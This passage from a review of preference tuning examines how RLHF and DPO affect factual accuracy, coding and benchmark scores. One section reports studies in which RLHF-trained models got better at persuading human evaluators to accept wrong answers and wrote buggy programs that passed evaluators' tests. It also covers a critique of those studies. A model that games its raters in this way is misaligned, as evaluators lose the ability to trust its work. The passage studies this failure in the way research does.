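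The last column shows that the trade-off can be avoided. On the AlpacaEval questions, training on the factual pairs kept almost all of the extra length and the extra correct claims, but brought the number of false claims back down to slightly below the SFT level. Judges liked these answers as much as those from standard DPO. The results evidently depended more on what the preferences rewarded than on the use of preferences itself. However, the factual preferences came from an automatic fact-checker, and it is uncertain whether human labelers would have had the same preferences.

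Lin and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that suggests why good training answers can make a model less accurate. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on biographies written with a search system's help. These were much more accurate than the model's own biographies, but training on them made the model less accurate than training on its own did. Using DPO to prefer the search-assisted biographies lowered the share of correct claims further, to 23.5%. The model probably learned to state kinds of details it did not know. When the researchers instead used the most accurate of the model's own attempts as the preferred answers, the share rose to 41.6%, from 37.9% after SFT on its own biographies.

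More recent work also attributes the problem to what the preferences reward. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) argues that people who judge a summary as a whole may overlook factual errors, and trains on automatic measures of consistency instead. Chaduvula (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, keeps the preference pairs but labels whether each answer is factual. The method swaps the answers if the preferred one is less factual, and gives extra weight to pairs that clearly differ in correctness. Across seven models, this lowered hallucination rates below those of both the starting models and standard DPO. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 42.4% to 8.4%.

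Training that uses no human preferences can also make a model less truthful. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared ordinary chat models with counterparts trained for long reasoning, either by large-scale reinforcement learning or by imitating another model's reasoning. The reasoning models hallucinated far more on TruthfulQA and two other benchmarks. Labelers' preference for fluent or detailed answers is therefore at most one of several reasons a model can become less truthful in later training.

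## Whether preference tuning improves accuracy and coding

Multiple-choice questions are scored by whether the model picks the right option, and coding problems by whether its program passes a set of tests. Length and presentation don't affect the score, so a change in style alone is unlikely to explain a gain. Better elicitation still could, because a model may have learned the material but scored badly only because it misinterpreted the task.

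### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistants

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and saw two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke harmful replies, such as help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful one so the reward model could learn to score such replies low.

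The team collected 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness from the first models. Another 54,000 came from a system that wrote several replies, usually 16, and kept those that an early reward model scored highest. Then, for about five weeks, the team retrained the reward model and the assistant roughly once a week and collected 22,000 more comparisons of the new assistants' replies. Reward models are least reliable at high scores, where they have seen few examples, and the weekly updates supplied more high-scoring examples.

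To test whether the fresh data helped because of its quality and not just its quantity, the team trained two 52-billion-parameter assistants on equal numbers of comparisons. One used only the earliest data, and the other used an even mixture from all three periods. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture. However, most of the benchmark results come from assistants trained before the weekly updates.

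Before reinforcement learning, the team trained each model to behave as if its prompt contained sample conversations with a good assistant, a step they liken to simple prompting. They did not train the models to imitate human-written answers, so the gains did not come from demonstrations of the kind OpenAI collected. But the study has no ordinary SFT model for comparison, so readers cannot tell from it what RLHF would have added to one.

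### Benchmark scores

The team tested general knowledge, science, common sense, trivia and story completion, mostly with multiple-choice questions. On zero-shot tests, where the model sees no examples before the question, the 13- and 52-billion-parameter assistants beat the plain language models on every benchmark except TriviaQA. On few-shot tests, which include a few examples, the assistants and the plain models scored about the same.

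Bai and colleagues report that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse after preference tuning. They caution that nearly all their comparisons were of replies from 52-billion-parameter models, which may have put the small ones at a disadvantage. The larger models did not show the loss of ability that human feedback was commonly feared to cause. OpenAI had mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to limit losses on public benchmarks, but Anthropic's large models kept their performance without this step.

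The difference between the two kinds of test fits well with the view that RLHF draws out abilities a model already has. Worked examples show a plain model what kind of answer is expected, and RLHF added little once the model had them. If RLHF had taught the models new facts or better reasoning, some advantage should have remained on the few-shot tests.

Bai and colleagues suggest that a truly helpful model should do as well without examples in the prompt as a plain model does with them. Their preference-tuned model fell far short of this standard. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where answers can't be hedged or padded, preference tuning closed slightly less than half of the gap between the plain model's scores with and without examples. The improvement was larger for larger models.

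### Coding without coding feedback

The coding result is the most striking in the study, because the crowdworkers' comparisons contained almost no code. The team started with models further trained on Python from GitHub and gave them the usual RLHF on ordinary conversation. They then tested the models on HumanEval, a benchmark that gives a model the first line and description of a Python function and runs the code it writes to complete it.

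RLHF lowered the coding scores of small models and raised those of larger ones. The larger models cannot have improved by learning to write code that pleased the crowdworkers, who mostly could not program and had not rewarded good code. Bai and colleagues think these models improved because they became better at following instructions in general.

The researchers also measured how often the 52-billion-parameter model solved problems when given many attempts. The pass@k score counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes the tests. If RLHF only made the model favor solutions it already found fairly often, its lead should shrink as k grows, because the model without RLHF would find them too. But the RLHF model stayed ahead at every k up to 100, even after the researchers chose the best sampling settings for each model.

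This is some evidence that training lets the model solve problems the original model could not, though 100 attempts is not very many. If the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training raises that to once in 100, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from about 10% to 63%, even though the original model could already solve it.

Other results point more firmly to elicitation. Bai and colleagues describe the coding gains from RLHF as modest, and putting a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt worked slightly better. RLHF also gave no advantage when the prompt contained buggy code, which tends to make models write worse code. If RLHF had trained the model to write correct code regardless of the prompt, it should have helped there.

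### How far training moved the models

Bai and colleagues also looked at how reward grows as a model moves away from its starting point. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of the logarithm in the drift penalty:

D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over answers from π of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π₀ is the starting model and π is the model being trained. For much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of this divergence, so doubling the gain required about four times the divergence.

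Reward rises with the square root of the divergence as long as training changes the starting model by only a small amount δ. The divergence is zero when the trained and starting models are identical and cannot be negative, so it has no term proportional to δ and grows with δ². Reward grows with δ itself because nobody had optimized the starting model for reward, so a small change in the right direction increases reward immediately.

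Selecting the best of many answers from an unchanged model gives a similar curve. Bai and colleagues conjecture that training in the square-root region may only focus a model on some of its existing behaviors, and that new skills may appear outside that region. They call the distinction "subtle, perhaps ill-defined."

Even if they are right, selection can make very rare answers common, as the formula from Rafailov and colleagues implies. Keeping the top k of N answers produces a divergence of log(N/k), so a divergence of 10 corresponds to keeping one answer in about 22,000. The divergence during Anthropic's training typically stayed below 100, which allows far stricter selection. The curve also shows the reward model's score, not accuracy. The curve is compatible with elicitation, but the same mathematics would apply to the early part of almost any smooth training process.

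### Errors that raters miss

Human raters often lack the answer key that a benchmark has, so training on their choices can correct only the errors they notice. Bai and colleagues asked hired writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, then had crowdworkers compare the writers' final replies with the models'. To avoid picking flattering examples, they generated 17 replies to each prompt and used the one their reward model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained to be helpful and harmless over the writers 56% of the time, and the one trained only to be helpful 51% of the time.

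Bai and colleagues treat this near-parity with caution. Many of the writers' prompts were easy and unlike what people would need from an assistant. In one, a user asks about the origin of the word "gaol", and the model's fluent reply contains small mistakes that most readers would not catch without looking them up. The team warns that training stops penalizing errors once they become this subtle. Crowdworkers also often preferred replies with broken web links.

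The reward model inherited this weakness. In a human-written test conversation, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it confidently gives an explanation with several errors, such as giving the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. The reward model scored the second reply much higher.

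Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this worse. They used programming problems, with an average of 34 tests each, and two-choice questions about long stories. For the story questions, a seven-billion-parameter model had to pick an answer and argue for it. They trained it with PPO against two reward models, one built from human preferences on a public chatbot leaderboard and the other from people's judgements of such arguments.

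They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether answers were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The evaluators did not know which answers came from the trained model, and they were paid more for correct judgements.

| | Stories, leaderboard reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers that evaluators approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
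| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but correctness barely changed. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the extra approvals. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models' answers were correct more often and misled people far less often.

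In the programming experiment, there were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the team instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which imitates what hurried evaluators do. This reward agreed with the evaluators' judgements almost as closely as the evaluators agreed with each other. Still, the result is better evidence of the danger of weak checks in general than of the effect of preference data.

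The story experiments have a more serious problem. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports that the training code cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain the answer. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. A model trained this way can learn to write convincing answers but not to find the correct ones. In the paper's rerun of the original setup, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

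They repeated the experiment with the leaderboard-style reward and gave both models the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a response included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They point out that many developers cut long inputs to save computation, and say they deliberately kept the stories from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long documents. That fairly describes some human feedback, but their paper had presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention either condition.

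Accuracy rose 23 points in the repaired experiment, which is good evidence that a reward based on human preferences can raise accuracy. How much the model learned is less clear. It started at chance on a two-option test, which Chandna and colleagues attribute mostly to a weak SFT stage. RLHF may therefore have brought out reading ability that Llama 3.1 already had. They tested only one of the three setups and did not rerun the human evaluation. They also doubt that truncated inputs explain most of the programming result. The risk Wen and colleagues describe is still plausible wherever raters cannot check an answer, but their story experiments do not show that ordinary RLHF leaves accuracy unchanged.

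### The same model before and after preference tuning

Some open projects now publish a model's scores after each stage of training. After preference tuning, these projects usually apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses no preferences and rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, took the base version of Llama 3.1 through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The DPO stage used pairs that set the SFT model's answers against other models' answers. These are the scores for the largest version, with 405 billion parameters:

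| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| HumanEval (code, ten attempts) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| HumanEval+ (code, stricter tests) | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| IFEval (obeying precise instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
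| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, length-controlled win rate) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

Preference tuning improved instruction following and general knowledge by more than two points each and coding by about one. It lowered the score on harder mathematics by 3.5 points, and RLVR later raised that score to 67.3. Someone who compared only the SFT and final models could wrongly attribute the mathematics gain to preference tuning.

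Lambert and colleagues report that DPO raised the average over nine benchmarks, excluding safety, from 76.3 to 79.0. About four fifths of that rise comes from AlpacaEval, which tests chat. The average of the other eight rose from 82.1 to 82.6. Preference tuning did not harm ability overall, but nearly all of its measured benefit was in judges' preferences, which improved even with length held equal.

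*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim about the Allen Institute for AI's next generation of open models. The team used the same three stages to train a model that reasons at length before answering, and reports gains at each stage. According to the paper, the preference pairs extended the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone could provide and prepared it for reinforcement learning. If so, preference tuning does more than polish answers. The finished 32-billion-parameter model scored 96.2 on MATH, but that score also reflects a long run of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of preference tuning. For the ordinary chat model, the team chose preference data that encouraged shorter answers.

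Small models are now trained in similar sequences of stages. The one-billion-parameter model in *Limite 1B* (2026) went through DPO before three rounds of reinforcement learning, with more SFT before the last round. With so many stages, a finished model's score is very weak evidence of what any one of them contributed.

Training against a learned reward can also raise coding scores substantially. In Wang's experiments, the standard RLHF algorithm raised the seven-billion-parameter model's score on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, from 48.2 to 62.0, even though the reward model judged general answers and did not run any code. The 32-billion-parameter model stayed at 75.8, and both models slipped slightly on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Wang warns that several of the differences are within the noise of a single training run. The 14-point gain is probably too large to be noise,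 but the larger model's lack of improvement suggests that the smaller one had been failing problems it was already able to solve, perhaps because it misread instructions or formatted its code badly.

The clearest recent counterexample is in instruction following, the ability RLHF is best known for improving. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two already tuned models against an open reward model, using 13,000 open-ended prompts that included instruction-following tasks. On IFBench, which tests precise instructions, Qwen3-4B fell from 29.22 to 26.89 and the larger GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 53.00 to 40.11. Their creative-writing scores, judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 16.5 to 48.2 and from 47.5 to 80.6, respectively. Both models' averages across the study's three benchmarks also rose, which masked the drop on IFBench.

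Extra length does not seem to have caused the lower IFBench scores. Weng and colleagues trained versions whose answers were about a third shorter than those from standard training, and these scored even lower, at 25.96 and 39.00. More likely, the reward model gave too little weight to exact compliance, so training reduced it in favor of qualities that earned higher rewards. Lambert and colleagues included preference pairs made specifically for precise instructions, and their model improved on IFEval after DPO.
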